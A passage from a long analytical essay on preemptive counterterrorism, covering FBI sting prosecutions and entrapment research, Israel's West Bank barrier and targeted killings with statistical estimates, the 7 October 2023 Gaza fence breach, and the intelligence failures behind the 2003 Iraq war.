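Prosecutors also needed a charge they could bring before an attack. They found it in two laws from the 1990s against *material support*. The first bans helping with a terrorist crime. The second bans helping any foreign group on the State Department's terrorist list, even if the supporter intends no violence. Help includes money, training, equipment and the supporter's own labour. The maximum sentence under the second law is now 20 years, or life if somebody dies. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that this law could even cover teaching a listed group to settle disputes peacefully. Someone who boards a plane to join such a group has already committed the crime of attempting to support it.

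### A sting from first contact to sentence

In an undercover sting, an informant or agent poses as a terrorist, offers a suspect help with an attack and supplies a weapon that does not work. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter FBI rules, recounts the case of the "Newburgh Four". In 2008 Shahed Hussain, a paid FBI informant, met James Cromitie in the car park of a mosque in Newburgh, a poor town north of New York City. Hussain claimed to represent a Pakistani terrorist group. He later testified that Cromitie had said early on that he wanted to die a martyr and "do something to America", but nobody recorded those first conversations.

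Months of recorded talk followed, much of it antisemitic, with little action. In early 2009 Cromitie avoided Hussain for about six weeks. He came back after losing his job, and Hussain offered him up to $250,000, according to *Judge orders release of Newburgh 4 framed by FBI* (2023) in the socialist weekly The Militant. Cromitie recruited three other men with criminal records, David Williams, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen. Hussain drove several of them to Connecticut to see the supposed bombs, and crossing the state line helped make the plot a federal crime. On 20 May 2009 the men placed the bombs outside two synagogues in the Bronx. They also planned to fire a missile at military aircraft. The FBI had supplied both the bombs and the missile, and all of them were fake. The police arrested the men that night.

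A jury convicted all four in October 2010. The law required at least 25 years for the missile charges, so the FBI's choice of weapon determined the minimum sentence. Judge Colleen McMahon criticised the operation but imposed that minimum in 2011. An appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2013, although it recognised how much of the crime the informant had devised and paid for. Under federal law, a defendant has been entrapped only if the government induced the crime and he was not already disposed to commit it. Two of the three judges concluded from Cromitie's early words to Hussain that he was already disposed to commit the crime, and the third dissented.

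McMahon freed the other three in July 2023, after more than 14 years in custody. In her release order in *United States v. Williams*, McMahon (2023) called the case an "FBI-orchestrated conspiracy". She ordered Cromitie's release in January 2024. After the first ruling, the Brennan Center noted that the FBI rules that had allowed the operation were still in force.

### The dispute over stings

More than half of American terrorism prosecutions after 2001 involved an informant or undercover agent. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, coded 580 prosecutions for signs of entrapment, such as the government proposing the crime or offering money. Of these, 317 involved an informant or undercover agent, and most of those showed such signs, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*.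 The journalist Trevor Aaronson had earlier counted 158 defendants in sting cases and judged that an agent provocateur controlled by the FBI had led 49 of them into their plots.

Human Rights Watch's *Illusion of Justice* (2014) follows 27 federal cases from the first inquiry to prison. It concludes that the FBI chose targets for their religion and ethnicity, and that in some cases it created terrorists out of law-abiding people. The 27 cases were selected from more than 500, so they show what agents sometimes did but not how often. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk measured how often cases showed warning signs of entrapment. Those signs do not prove entrapment, because a man who would have bombed a train station anyway might also accept an informant's money. The two researchers proposed that agents should need reasonable suspicion before they induce anyone to commit a crime, and that courts should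 ask how likely the defendant was to offend without prompting.

The Justice Department defends stings as a way to test whether a suspect will go through with an attack when nobody can get hurt. Its preferred example was Mohamed Osman Mohamud, who was 19 when he tried to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon, in November 2010. Undercover agents had asked what he was willing to do for the cause, with prayer among the choices, and reminded him that children would be at the event. He dialled the number he thought would set off the bomb. Eric Holder, then Attorney General, said he made no apologies for the agents' conduct. A jury rejected Mohamud's claim of entrapment, a judge sentenced him to 30 years, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2016.

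Courts have sided with the government in nearly all such cases. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) finds that the entrapment defence has nonetheless contributed to some acquittals, hung juries and lighter sentences, contrary to the common claim that it has never worked. Prosecutors have also dropped charges rather than face the defence at a retrial. In April 2022 a jury acquitted two men of plotting to kidnap the governor of Michigan after their lawyers argued entrapment.

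The courts' record is weaker evidence for the merits of stings than it seems. The entrapment defence depends on the defendant's disposition, so angry talk can defeat it even when the suspect had no plan, money or weapon. Aziz (2023), a law professor who built a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims, argues that prosecutors use offensive but lawful social media posts as proof of disposition. A jury also doesn't have to decide whether the defendant would have found a real bomb-maker.

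### Why arrests do not measure attacks prevented

The number of attacks that stings prevent depends on the answer to that last question. For each plot, let q be the chance that the plotters would have gone ahead without the government's help, and s the chance that their attack would then have succeeded. The expected number of attacks prevented is the sum of q × s over all the plots that arrests ended.

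Suppose that police arrest 100 people in 25 plots, and that half of all real attempts would succeed. If one plot in ten would have gone ahead without the informant, the arrests prevented 25 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about one attack. If eight in ten would have gone ahead, they prevented ten. The number of arrests is the same in both cases. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true share of plots that would have gone ahead without an informant. An agency can also make more arrests by hiring more informants, even if the number of attackers stays the same.

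Arrest and conviction counts are also hard to interpret. The four convictions in Newburgh represent one plot at most. "Terrorism-related" convictions can include lying to investigators and immigration fraud, and in 2007 the Justice Department's Inspector General found that 24 of the 26 terrorism statistics he checked were inaccurate. Some successes never produce an arrest. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) that she would rather know how many networks the Bureau had exposed and halted, a point she made about spies that also applies to terrorists.

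Better evidence comes from plots in which the means of attack were real. Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver in Colorado, trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan and made explosives for an attack on the New York subway. In September 2009 he emailed an al-Qaeda address for help with the recipe, and analysts monitoring that address saw the message. This monitoring was targeted, unlike the bulk collection of phone records. Task-force agents followed him to New York and arrested him within days of his return to Colorado. In this case q was close to 1. Stewart and Mueller, whose cost-benefit test the task forces pass, also credit policing and tip-offs with foiling many American plots, mostly outside aviation.

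### Detention, registration and informants in mosques

Muslims in the United States suffered most of the harm from the new approach. In the year after the attacks, the government held 762 foreigners on immigration charges in connection with the investigation, and charged none of them with a part in the attacks. Officials kept them until the FBI cleared them, which took 80 days on average. The Inspector General reported in 2003 that agents in New York had made little effort to separate real suspects from people they had come across by chance, and that guards at a Brooklyn jail had abused some detainees.

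In 2002 the government also began requiring male visitors aged 16 and over from 25 countries, all mainly Muslim except North Korea, to report for fingerprinting, photographs and questioning. The programme, called special registration, registered about 83,000 people. Officials began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them, mostly for visa violations, and no known terrorism conviction resulted. The government suspended the programme in 2011 and abolished it in 2016. Special registration failed as preemption because it selected people by nationality, which barely predicts whether someone is planning an attack, and because an attacker could avoid it by not reporting.

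The FBI's use of informants in mosques may have caused a mild form of backlash. In 2006 Craig Monteilh, posing as a convert for the FBI, began to record worshippers in southern California. His talk of violence alarmed them so much that they reported him to the FBI and got a court order to keep him away. Human Rights Watch argues that such operations alienate the communities best placed to report a real plotter. The legal scholars Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq found some support for this in a 2010 survey of Muslims in New York, in which people who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to cooperate. However, the survey recorded only what people said they would do, and nobody has measured how many tips the FBI lost by using informants.

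### The task forces in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has moved far more agents away from counterterrorism and other traditional work than Robert Mueller moved into counterterrorism in 2002. Nearly a quarter of the FBI's roughly 13,000 agents were on immigration enforcement by October 2025, according to Bureau data that Senator Mark Warner obtained. *The Intercept* later counted 279 agents who had worked on immigration before January 2025 and more than 6,500 who had by September. Latin Times' *Senate Democrats Say Bondi, Patel Redirected 9,000 FBI Workers* reports both counts without reconciling them. The larger count may include agents who spent only part of their time on immigration.

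These moves can be reversed quickly, at least on paper. In June 2025, after American strikes on Iran, officials discussed sending a couple of thousand agents back to counterterrorism and cyber threats, according to sources cited in ABC News' *FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism*. But in October 2026 NPR reported that counterintelligence squads in many field offices had 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled. The FBI called that false and said it had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people.

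While agents were moving out, President Donald Trump gave the terrorism task forces a broader job. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), orders the task forces to investigate political violence, recruitment for it and the people who fund it. Its stated aim is to "intervene in criminal conspiracies before they result in violent political acts". It also lists beliefs that Trump considers common threads behind the violence, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender.

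The FBI has since set up a mission centre to carry out the memorandum, and 13 IRS employees work there, according to records in Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*. In June 2026 the Justice Department charged 15 people in Minnesota with conspiring to impede immigration officers. Defenders say the memorandum targets violence, not ideas, as IBTimes UK's *What Is Trump's NSPM-7 Memo and How Does It Target 'Anti-Capitalism'* reports, and the Justice Department denies that it infringes free speech.

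The memorandum creates no new crime, but task-force officers don't need one to start investigating. The 2008 guidelines already let them open an assessment, and send in an informant, without facts that suggest wrongdoing, as Chip Gibbons of the civil-liberties group Defending Rights and Dissent points out in Common Dreams' *Marking One Year of NSPM-7, Rights Advocates Call On Congress*. Trump's list gives those officers a set of opinions to start from. Millions of people hold these opinions, which makes them about as poor a guide to who will attack as the nationalities on the 2002 registration list.

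## Israel's barrier and targeted killings, 2000–2006, and the Gaza fence in 2023

So few people attempted attacks in the United States after 2001 that nobody could measure how many the FBI prevented. Israel's security service, by contrast, recorded more than 200 attacks a month from the Palestinian territories in 2001 and 2002. The government used hardening and preemption against the same attackers at the same time.

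Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza in the 1967 war, and from 1993 it handed some powers of government there to a Palestinian Authority. In July 2000 a summit on a final peace agreement failed. On 28 September Ariel Sharon, the Israeli opposition leader, visited the holy site in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, and a Palestinian uprising, the Second Intifada, began. At first gunmen shot at soldiers and settlers in the occupied territories. Then two Islamist groups, Hamas and Islamic Jihad, began sending suicide bombers into Israeli cities, and secular groups later did the same.

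Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, counted the bombings with data from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation.

| Period | Suicide attacks that killed Israelis | Suicide attacks that killed no Israelis | Israelis killed in suicide attacks | All Israelis killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, from 29 September | 0 | 2 | 0 | 42 |
| 2001 | 11 | 14 | 79 | 195 |
| 2002 | 32 | 26 | 215 | 439 |
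| 2003 | 16 | 6 | 137 | 199 |
| 2004 to 15 January 2005 | 8 | 8 | 54 | 119 |

Suicide bombers killed 23 more Israelis in the rest of 2005, 13 in 2006 and 3 in 2007. Researchers disagree about what caused this decline, because Israel responded to the bombings in three overlapping ways.

### Raids, killings and a fence

In March 2002, after suicide bombings had killed 79 people, the army took over the main Palestinian cities of the West Bank in an offensive called Operation Defensive Shield. Soldiers searched for bomb workshops and arrested suspects, and they kept raiding the cities for years.

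Israel had begun its targeted killings earlier, in November 2000. It had carried out about 151 by June 2004, according to *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?* (Hafez and Hatfield, 2006). Most were missile strikes from helicopters or drones, but Israeli agents also booby-trapped cars and telephone booths. An Israeli general, Giora Eiland, set out four conditions for a killing: arrest was nearly impossible, the target was important, the target was preparing an attack, and the strike was unlikely to kill many civilians. When Israel killed Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, in March 2004, 60 per cent of Israelis in a newspaper poll approved, although 81 per cent expected more terrorism as a result.

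The barrier began at the end of 2001, when the Jerusalem police and contractors who volunteered their labour started to block the routes that bombers were using. The government began the full West Bank barrier in the second quarter of 2002, and by the end of 2009 about 495 of a planned 560 kilometres were in operation.

Most of the barrier is a chain-link fence with sensors that alert soldiers when somebody touches or cuts it. A ditch on the Palestinian side stops vehicles, and dirt tracks on the Israeli side show the footprints of anyone who has crossed. The strip, including patrol roads, is usually 50 to 80 metres wide. About 40 kilometres are concrete wall, meant to stop gunmen from firing at Israeli roads. Palestinians can cross only at checkpoints and gates.

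### What happened as the barrier grew

The most detailed evidence on the barrier comes from a study by Simon Perry and his co-authors, the criminologists who defended partial displacement against the economists. They obtained Israel Security Agency records of 17,706 attacks from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011. The Global Terrorism Database, which relies on press reports, lists only 1,236 for the same years, even including those from Gaza. Suicide bombings made up less than 5 per cent of attacks inside Israel between 2002 and 2006 but caused more than half of the deaths.

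Their main equation compares each quarter with the one before:

ΔY(t) = b₀ + b₁ΔI(t−1) + b₂ΔO(t−1) + rΔY(t−1) + Δe(t)

Δ is the change since the previous quarter, and Y is the number of attacks or deaths on the Israeli side. I is 0 before construction began and 1 afterwards, O is the share of the planned barrier in operation, and e is the error term. The immediate effect of the barrier is b₁, and the effect of the finished barrier is b₁ + b₂.

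For deaths, b₁ is −54 a quarter and b₂ is −131, both statistically significant. For attacks of all kinds, b₁ is −92, but b₂ is +103 with a standard error of 238, so the data give almost no information about the long-run effect on the number of attacks.

The estimated fall of 185 deaths cannot be right, because attackers killed an average of 17 people a quarter on the Israeli side before the barrier. The equation probably exaggerates the effect because construction began just after the worst quarter of the uprising. Construction also began in the quarter when the army carried out most of Operation Defensive Shield, so the variable I measures the effect of the offensive as much as that of the fence. Perry and his colleagues checked several other explanations, including police numbers, the ceasefire of February 2005 and changes in the groups' funding, but none of these checks separates the barrier's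 effect from the offensive's.

Israel built the barrier in sections, which provides better evidence of its effect. Perry and his colleagues divided the route into six segments and estimated the effect on each one they could. They measured effects in standard deviations of the pre-barrier figures and counted 0.8 as large. On the northern stretch from Salem to Elkana, which Israel built first because the worst attacks were there, deaths inside Israel fell by 4.4 standard deviations in the long run and attacks by 1.6.

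In the segment that contains Jerusalem, by contrast, attacks rose by 3.2 in the long run. About 250,000 Palestinians live in and around the city, many with Israeli papers that let them move freely, so the barrier could not separate attackers from targets. Guns and explosives were hard to carry through checkpoints, and attackers increasingly used petrol bombs and knives, which need little planning and no organisation. Perry and his colleagues call this adaptation rather than displacement, since the people with knives were probably not the ones who had organised suicide bombings. The new methods usually killed fewer people. In the rest of Israel, attacks fell by 1.9.

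Perry and his colleagues also checked whether attacks had moved to places the barrier did not protect. They found no rise on the southernmost stretch, where Israel had built nothing. This is a weak test, because that stretch had fewer than three attacks a quarter before 2002 and lies far from the northern towns that sent many of the bombers. They also found that attacks on Israelis on the Palestinian side of the barrier mostly fell, although settlers there were an obvious alternative target. The area around Jerusalem was again the exception, with more attacks but fewer deaths.

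A fence alone cannot easily explain why people on its unprotected side were safer. Perry and his colleagues therefore use "the Barrier" to mean the fence together with the patrols, checkpoints and raids that went with it, and they consider it a mistake to separate them. On their account, hardening made preemption easier. The fence made it harder to get a bomber into Israel, so the organisers needed more accomplices to find a way round, and each new accomplice meant more messages that the security services could intercept. Because fewer attackers got through, the security services could also shift effort from chasing bombers inside Israel to arresting people in the West Bank.

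Some of the evidence for that account comes from the agency that was fighting the bombers. Amjad Abidi, an Islamic Jihad leader in Jenin, told its interrogators that the barrier had forced him to change targets. The agency also let the researchers examine its secret records of warnings from 1999 to 2009, in which the number of specific threats hardly changed. This suggests that the groups still wanted to attack but failed more often. However, outsiders cannot check those records, and the number of warnings may rise when an agency recruits more informants.

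The raids alone might explain much of the fall. Schachter (2010), in *Unusually Quiet*, lists the army's nearly constant operations in the West Bank, the Palestinian Authority's own security forces and the unfinished barrier as reasons for the later calm. Jaeger and Paserman included the barrier's length in their weekly equations up to April 2004 and found no detectable relation with Israeli deaths. Each extra 10 kilometres was associated with 0.003 fewer deaths a week (standard error 0.054). But this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of one death a week for every 100 kilometres, and the barrier was still short in those years.

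### Arrests, killings and the stock of attackers

Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005), in *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, analysed the raids and killings with a *terror-stock model*. The number of suicide bombings depends on how many people are available to plan and carry them out, and Israel's measures change that number. In a simplified form:

expected bombings in month t = a × S(t)

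S(t+1) = S(t) + R + (g − 1)K(t) + (h − 1)A(t)

S is the stock of available attackers, and a is the average number of bombings each one produces per month. R is the number who would join anyway, minus those who leave or die in attacks. K is the number of suspects Israel kills, and A is the number it arrests. Each killing removes one person and brings in g recruits, and each arrest removes one and brings in h. Killing reduces the stock only if g is less than 1.

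Suppose a group has 100 attackers, a is 0.05 and R is zero, so Israel can expect five bombings a month. If Israel kills ten attackers and each death brings in two recruits, the group grows to 110 and expected bombings rise to 5.5. If Israel arrests ten instead and every two arrests bring in one recruit, the group shrinks to 95 and expected bombings fall to 4.75. These figures are invented, but they match the direction of the estimates. In three years of data, Kaplan and his co-authors found that killings were followed by more bombings, and they credited preventive arrests with most of the decline in bombings.

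In *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel*, Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal (2006) reached the same conclusion with a more flexible model of monthly data from 2001 to 2003. They also found limited evidence that Israel intercepted a larger share of bombers when it expected more of them, which would cap the number of successful bombings.

The weak point of both papers is that nobody can count the stock. The model infers recruits from later bombings, so any rise in bombings after a killing appears as recruitment, whatever caused it. This is a serious worry because the deaths of suspected terrorists were associated with more estimated recruitment, but the deaths of Palestinian civilians were not. If anger drove recruitment, civilian deaths should have increased it too. Israel may instead have killed more suspects when groups were already preparing attacks.

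*The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) treated a terrorist group's capacity as a stock before this model did. It compared that capacity to pollution, which a government controls best by steady reduction and an occasional clean-up. Israel's nightly arrests and its 2002 offensive roughly fit that description.

To estimate the effect of targeted killings, Jaeger and Paserman compared strikes that killed their target with strikes that failed. The comparison is useful because whether a missile kills its target depends partly on luck. In the week after a successful strike, Palestinians killed 1.1 fewer Israelis than they otherwise would have, when the average was about 4.4 a week. Failed strikes had no statistically detectable effect. Over four weeks, the estimated effect of successful strikes was zero.

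They also asked whether attacks fell temporarily because the group had lost a leader or because Israel had added guards and closed checkpoints. Israel would probably tighten security everywhere after a killing. But attacks fell most from the district where the dead man had operated, which suggests that his group had lost some of its ability to attack.

The results for attempted attacks are less favourable to the killings. Counting failed suicide attacks as well as successful ones, Jaeger and Paserman estimated the change in the following month as

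1.341K − 0.226K²,

where K is the number of successful killings in a month. One killing adds about 1.1 attempts and three add about 2.0, the highest point of the curve. Only at about six killings a month does the curve come back to zero. Israel killed five or more targets in only four of the 43 months, so the part of the curve that favours killing rests on very few observations. The army's own count of attempts, which includes those it prevented, produced a curve of the same shape. But that count jumped after the 2002 offensive, perhaps only because soldiers inside the cities discovered more plots.

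Jaeger and Paserman found that Israel responded to suicide attacks that killed Israelis, with about 6.7 additional Palestinian deaths in the following week, but they found no significant increase after failed attacks. They see this as a sign of revenge, since a failed bombing would be just as useful a warning of further attacks.

Hafez and Hatfield studied 191 weeks and found that targeted killings had no effect on the number of Palestinian attacks, including those Israel foiled, in the same week or any of the next four. Their best model explained only 21 per cent of the variation, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. They also had few weeks without an Israeli response to use for comparison, because Israel responded to Palestinian attacks in all but 15 of the 191.

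These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers counted different things. Hafez and Hatfield counted attacks, so a roadside shooting and a bus bombing each counted as one, while Jaeger and Paserman counted deaths. A targeted killing that removed a skilled bomb-maker could therefore save lives for a week without changing the number of attacks. None of the studies supports the claim that targeted killings reduced Palestinian violence for long.

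The case for arrests over killings is also less firm than the two papers by Kaplan and his co-authors suggest. Under Eiland's conditions, Israel was supposed to kill only people it could hardly arrest, so the two measures were used against different people, often in different places. Mass arrests also required that soldiers could enter Palestinian cities at will. Still, an arrested man can be questioned, which is a plausible reason for arrests to work better than killings.

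Israel also demolished the family homes of suicide bombers. An army committee concluded in early 2005 that this did not work, and the army largely stopped. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2014) later compared places and months and found that suicide attacks fell immediately after these punitive demolitions. Attacks rose when the army destroyed houses because of their location rather than anything the owners had done. Force therefore provoked the most backlash when it fell on people who could not have avoided it.

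### Who paid

Many of the people who died in Israel's targeted killings were bystanders. B'Tselem's data up to April 2004 show 241 Palestinians killed, including 92 bystanders. Another list, by the economists Asaf and Noam Zussman, shows 317 dead, including 186 bystanders, but it probably counts some arrest raids that ended in gunfights. In their data, the average number of deaths per strike rose from 1.5 in 2000 to 3.6 in 2004. In the best-known case, in July 2002, an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza City house of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, killing him and more than a dozen other people, many of them children.

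In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court neither banned targeted killings outright nor approved them all. It ruled that the army may attack a civilian only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. For an active member of an armed group, that period can include his rest between attacks. The army must have reliable information about him and must arrest him instead if it can do so without undue risk. The expected harm to bystanders must not be out of proportion to the military benefit, and an independent inquiry must follow each strike.

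Most of the harm from the barrier fell on Palestinians who had attacked nobody. Perry and his colleagues write that almost all of it follows the Green Line, the 1949 armistice line between Israel and the West Bank. But the United Nations' humanitarian office calculates that about 85 per cent of the planned route runs inside the West Bank, and that the finished barrier would cut off about 9 per cent of the territory. A fence on the Green Line would have taken less land from Palestinians. Many farmers now need a permit to reach their own fields, through gates that the army may open only for the harvest.

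On 30 June 2004 the Israeli Supreme Court accepted that the government could build the barrier for security, but ordered it to reroute about 30 kilometres of the barrier near Jerusalem because the harm to villagers was out of proportion to the security gained. Nine days later the International Court of Justice went further in a non-binding advisory opinion. By 14 votes to one it found that the parts inside occupied territory violated international law, and that Israel should dismantle them and compensate the people harmed. The court was not convinced that Israel needed that route for its security. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge who dissented, thought the court had too little evidence about the attacks to decide.

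Palestinians also lost jobs because of the attacks themselves. *Harboring Terrorism*, a study of the same uprising, shows that a successful suicide attack raised unemployment in the bomber's home district by 5.3 per cent and reduced the number of people from the district who worked in Israel by 6.7 per cent. These losses might discourage neighbours from helping bombers, but they also affected people who had no influence over the bombers.

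The economists Elisa Cavatorta and Ben Groom reported in 2020 that Palestinians exposed to the wall had become more willing to take risks. Governments that fortify usually assume that greater danger won't change attackers' attitude to risk. If the wall made people bolder, it offset some of its own deterrent effect. However, Cavatorta and Groom measured attitudes to risk, not willingness to attack anyone.

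### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

Israel had completed a fence around Gaza in 1994, and most of the suicide bombers of the Second Intifada came from the West Bank. Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, and Hamas took control there in 2007. Hamas fighters dug tunnels under the fence, and Israel responded by building a new barrier about 65 kilometres long, which it finished in December 2021 at a cost of roughly $1.1 billion. The barrier had a steel fence some six metres high, cameras, radar, remote-controlled machine guns, and an underground concrete wall with sensors.

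On the morning of 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, Hamas launched thousands of rockets, which drove many soldiers into shelters. Drones dropped explosives on the cameras, remote-controlled guns and communication towers. Fighters then blew holes in the fence, and bulldozers widened them. The attackers overran army bases, killed about 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and took 251 hostages to Gaza.

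The Israeli army published its main inquiries in February 2025. They found that more than 5,000 attackers had crossed in three waves, against fewer than 800 soldiers on the border. The army had planned for a ground attack through at most eight points, while Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. Officers believed the new barrier had largely solved the problem of infiltration, and the army kept few troops behind it. The domestic security service, whose records Perry and his colleagues had used, published a summary of its own inquiry in March 2025. The service also admitted overestimating the barrier.

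Stewart and Mueller's formula treats layers as independent, but the barrier's parts depended on one another. The sensors, cameras and remote guns relied on the same communications, and soldiers needed the cameras to know where to go. Once the drones had cut those links, only the patrols were left, and there were too few of them.

Gaza also lacked much of what Perry and his colleagues meant by "the Barrier". In the West Bank, soldiers raided the far side almost every night and arrested people before they reached the fence. Israel had kept no garrison in Gaza for 18 years. It relied on air strikes, and on informants and intercepted messages to follow what Hamas was doing. The West Bank barrier's success therefore did not show that a fence could hold back an organised force that trained undisturbed behind it.

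More than a year before the 2023 attack, Israeli intelligence obtained a detailed Hamas plan, "Jericho Wall", for breaking through the fence and seizing army bases, but analysts judged it beyond the group's abilities. Women soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported fighters practising the assault. The army's inquiries traced the failure to heed these warnings to a belief that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza in peace. In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers judged several of those inquiries inadequate, but it too blamed a years-long failure to understand Hamas.

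In the last hours before the attack, Hamas fighters switched on dozens of mobile phones with Israeli SIM cards. Senior Israeli commanders discussed the signs overnight, judged an exercise more likely than an invasion, and did not put border troops on alert.

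## The Iraq war of 2003 and acting on uncertain intelligence

Before October 2023, Israeli analysts had Hamas's real plan of attack and did not believe it. Twenty years earlier, American analysts had made the opposite mistake about Iraq. They believed that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, was rebuilding his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 to disarm him, but the weapons did not exist.

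### The case for acting early

President George W. Bush's administration had set out its reasoning in the National Security Strategy of September 2002. The chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* begins with the Cold War, when the threat of retaliation restrained a cautious Soviet Union. Bush's officials argued that the same threat would not restrain terrorists who wanted to die and had no territory to lose. They also thought it less likely to restrain "rogue states", whose leaders gambled with their own people's lives and might sponsor terrorists.

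International law let a country strike first at an enemy about to attack, and lawyers usually looked for a visible sign, such as armies massing at a border. A smuggled weapon would give no such sign. The administration therefore proposed to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It called this preemption, although lawyers would call most wars of this kind preventive. The chapter also promised better intelligence and warned other countries not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied that the United States was claiming a right it denied to other countries, which might make those countries less willing to help against terrorists.

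Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly went further. Two months after the September attacks, intelligence officers told him that al-Qaeda's leaders had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Kandahar, according to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*. In a passage from his book that he read on PBS, the journalist Ron Suskind wrote that Cheney said the government should respond to even a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get the bomb as if the help were certain. Suskind called this the one percent doctrine, and told The American Prospect that it guided American policy for years. Cheney was talking about Pakistan, not Iraq, and the evidence that his remark became a general rule is Suskind's own reporting.

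### The tubes and Curveball

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise force, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment. They wrote it in under three weeks and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, that it had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and that it probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission (2005), which Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

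The nuclear judgment rested mainly on aluminium tubes. According to The New York Times, the agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes made of an extremely hard alloy from Hong Kong. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought them better suited to 81-millimetre rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* points out that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

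An army intelligence centre told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The centre was wrong, but it specialised in conventional weapons, so its opinion made the CIA more confident. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. Only the State Department's analysts rejected the judgment that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Energy Department had doubts about the tubes but accepted the judgment on other grounds. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported no evidence that Iraq was buying the tubes for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

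The judgment about biological weapons depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports about mobile factories. Its officers did not check whether he was reliable, because they thought that was the analysts' job.

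The agencies told policymakers that several sources supported Curveball's claim about the trailers. There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one a fabricator in May 2002 but had never withdrawn his report, and another took back his story after the war. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

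A CIA division chief told the WMD Commission that a foreign intelligence officer had warned him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be inventing his story. At a meeting in December, a group chief on his staff argued against relying on Curveball, but the analyst who handled the case won the argument. The CIA's deputy director did not remember hearing of these doubts. Secretary of State Colin Powell did not hear of them before he used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA withdrew the reports in May 2004, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

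### What the inquiries found

After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team of more than 1,000 people, searched the country. Charles Duelfer's final report for the group, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Two trailers that the CIA had taken for mobile biological weapons factories almost certainly made hydrogen. Duelfer also judged that Saddam hoped to revive his programmes once UN sanctions ended.

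In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats unanimously approved a report that blamed failures of analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. The committee found that most of the main judgments in the prewar intelligence estimate overstated the evidence or lacked support. It also found that analysts had based one inference on another without passing on the doubts. They concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons partly because it seemed to be moving them, and they thought it was moving them largely because they had seen a certain type of tanker truck. If each of three such steps is 70 per cent likely given those before it, the whole chain is only about 34 per cent likely.

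Both American inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Some Democrats on the committee objected that senior officials were already stating their conclusions in public while the analysts worked. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared the 2002 estimate with earlier ones and concluded that the sudden shift suggested undue influence by policymakers, but did not prove it. Analysts who denied being pressured could still have known which answer their superiors expected.

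Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in July 2016 after seven years. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) concluded that the war was not a last resort, because diplomatic options remained and UN inspectors, who had returned in November 2002, were reporting better cooperation. It also found that the American government alone had decided the timing. According to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report delivers devastating critique on Blair and the Iraq war*, the inquiry found that Saddam posed no imminent threat and that containment could have continued for some time. Daniel Thornton of the Institute for Government highlights the finding that officials should have told Prime Minister Tony Blair that they had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making weapons.

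### How much three reports are worth

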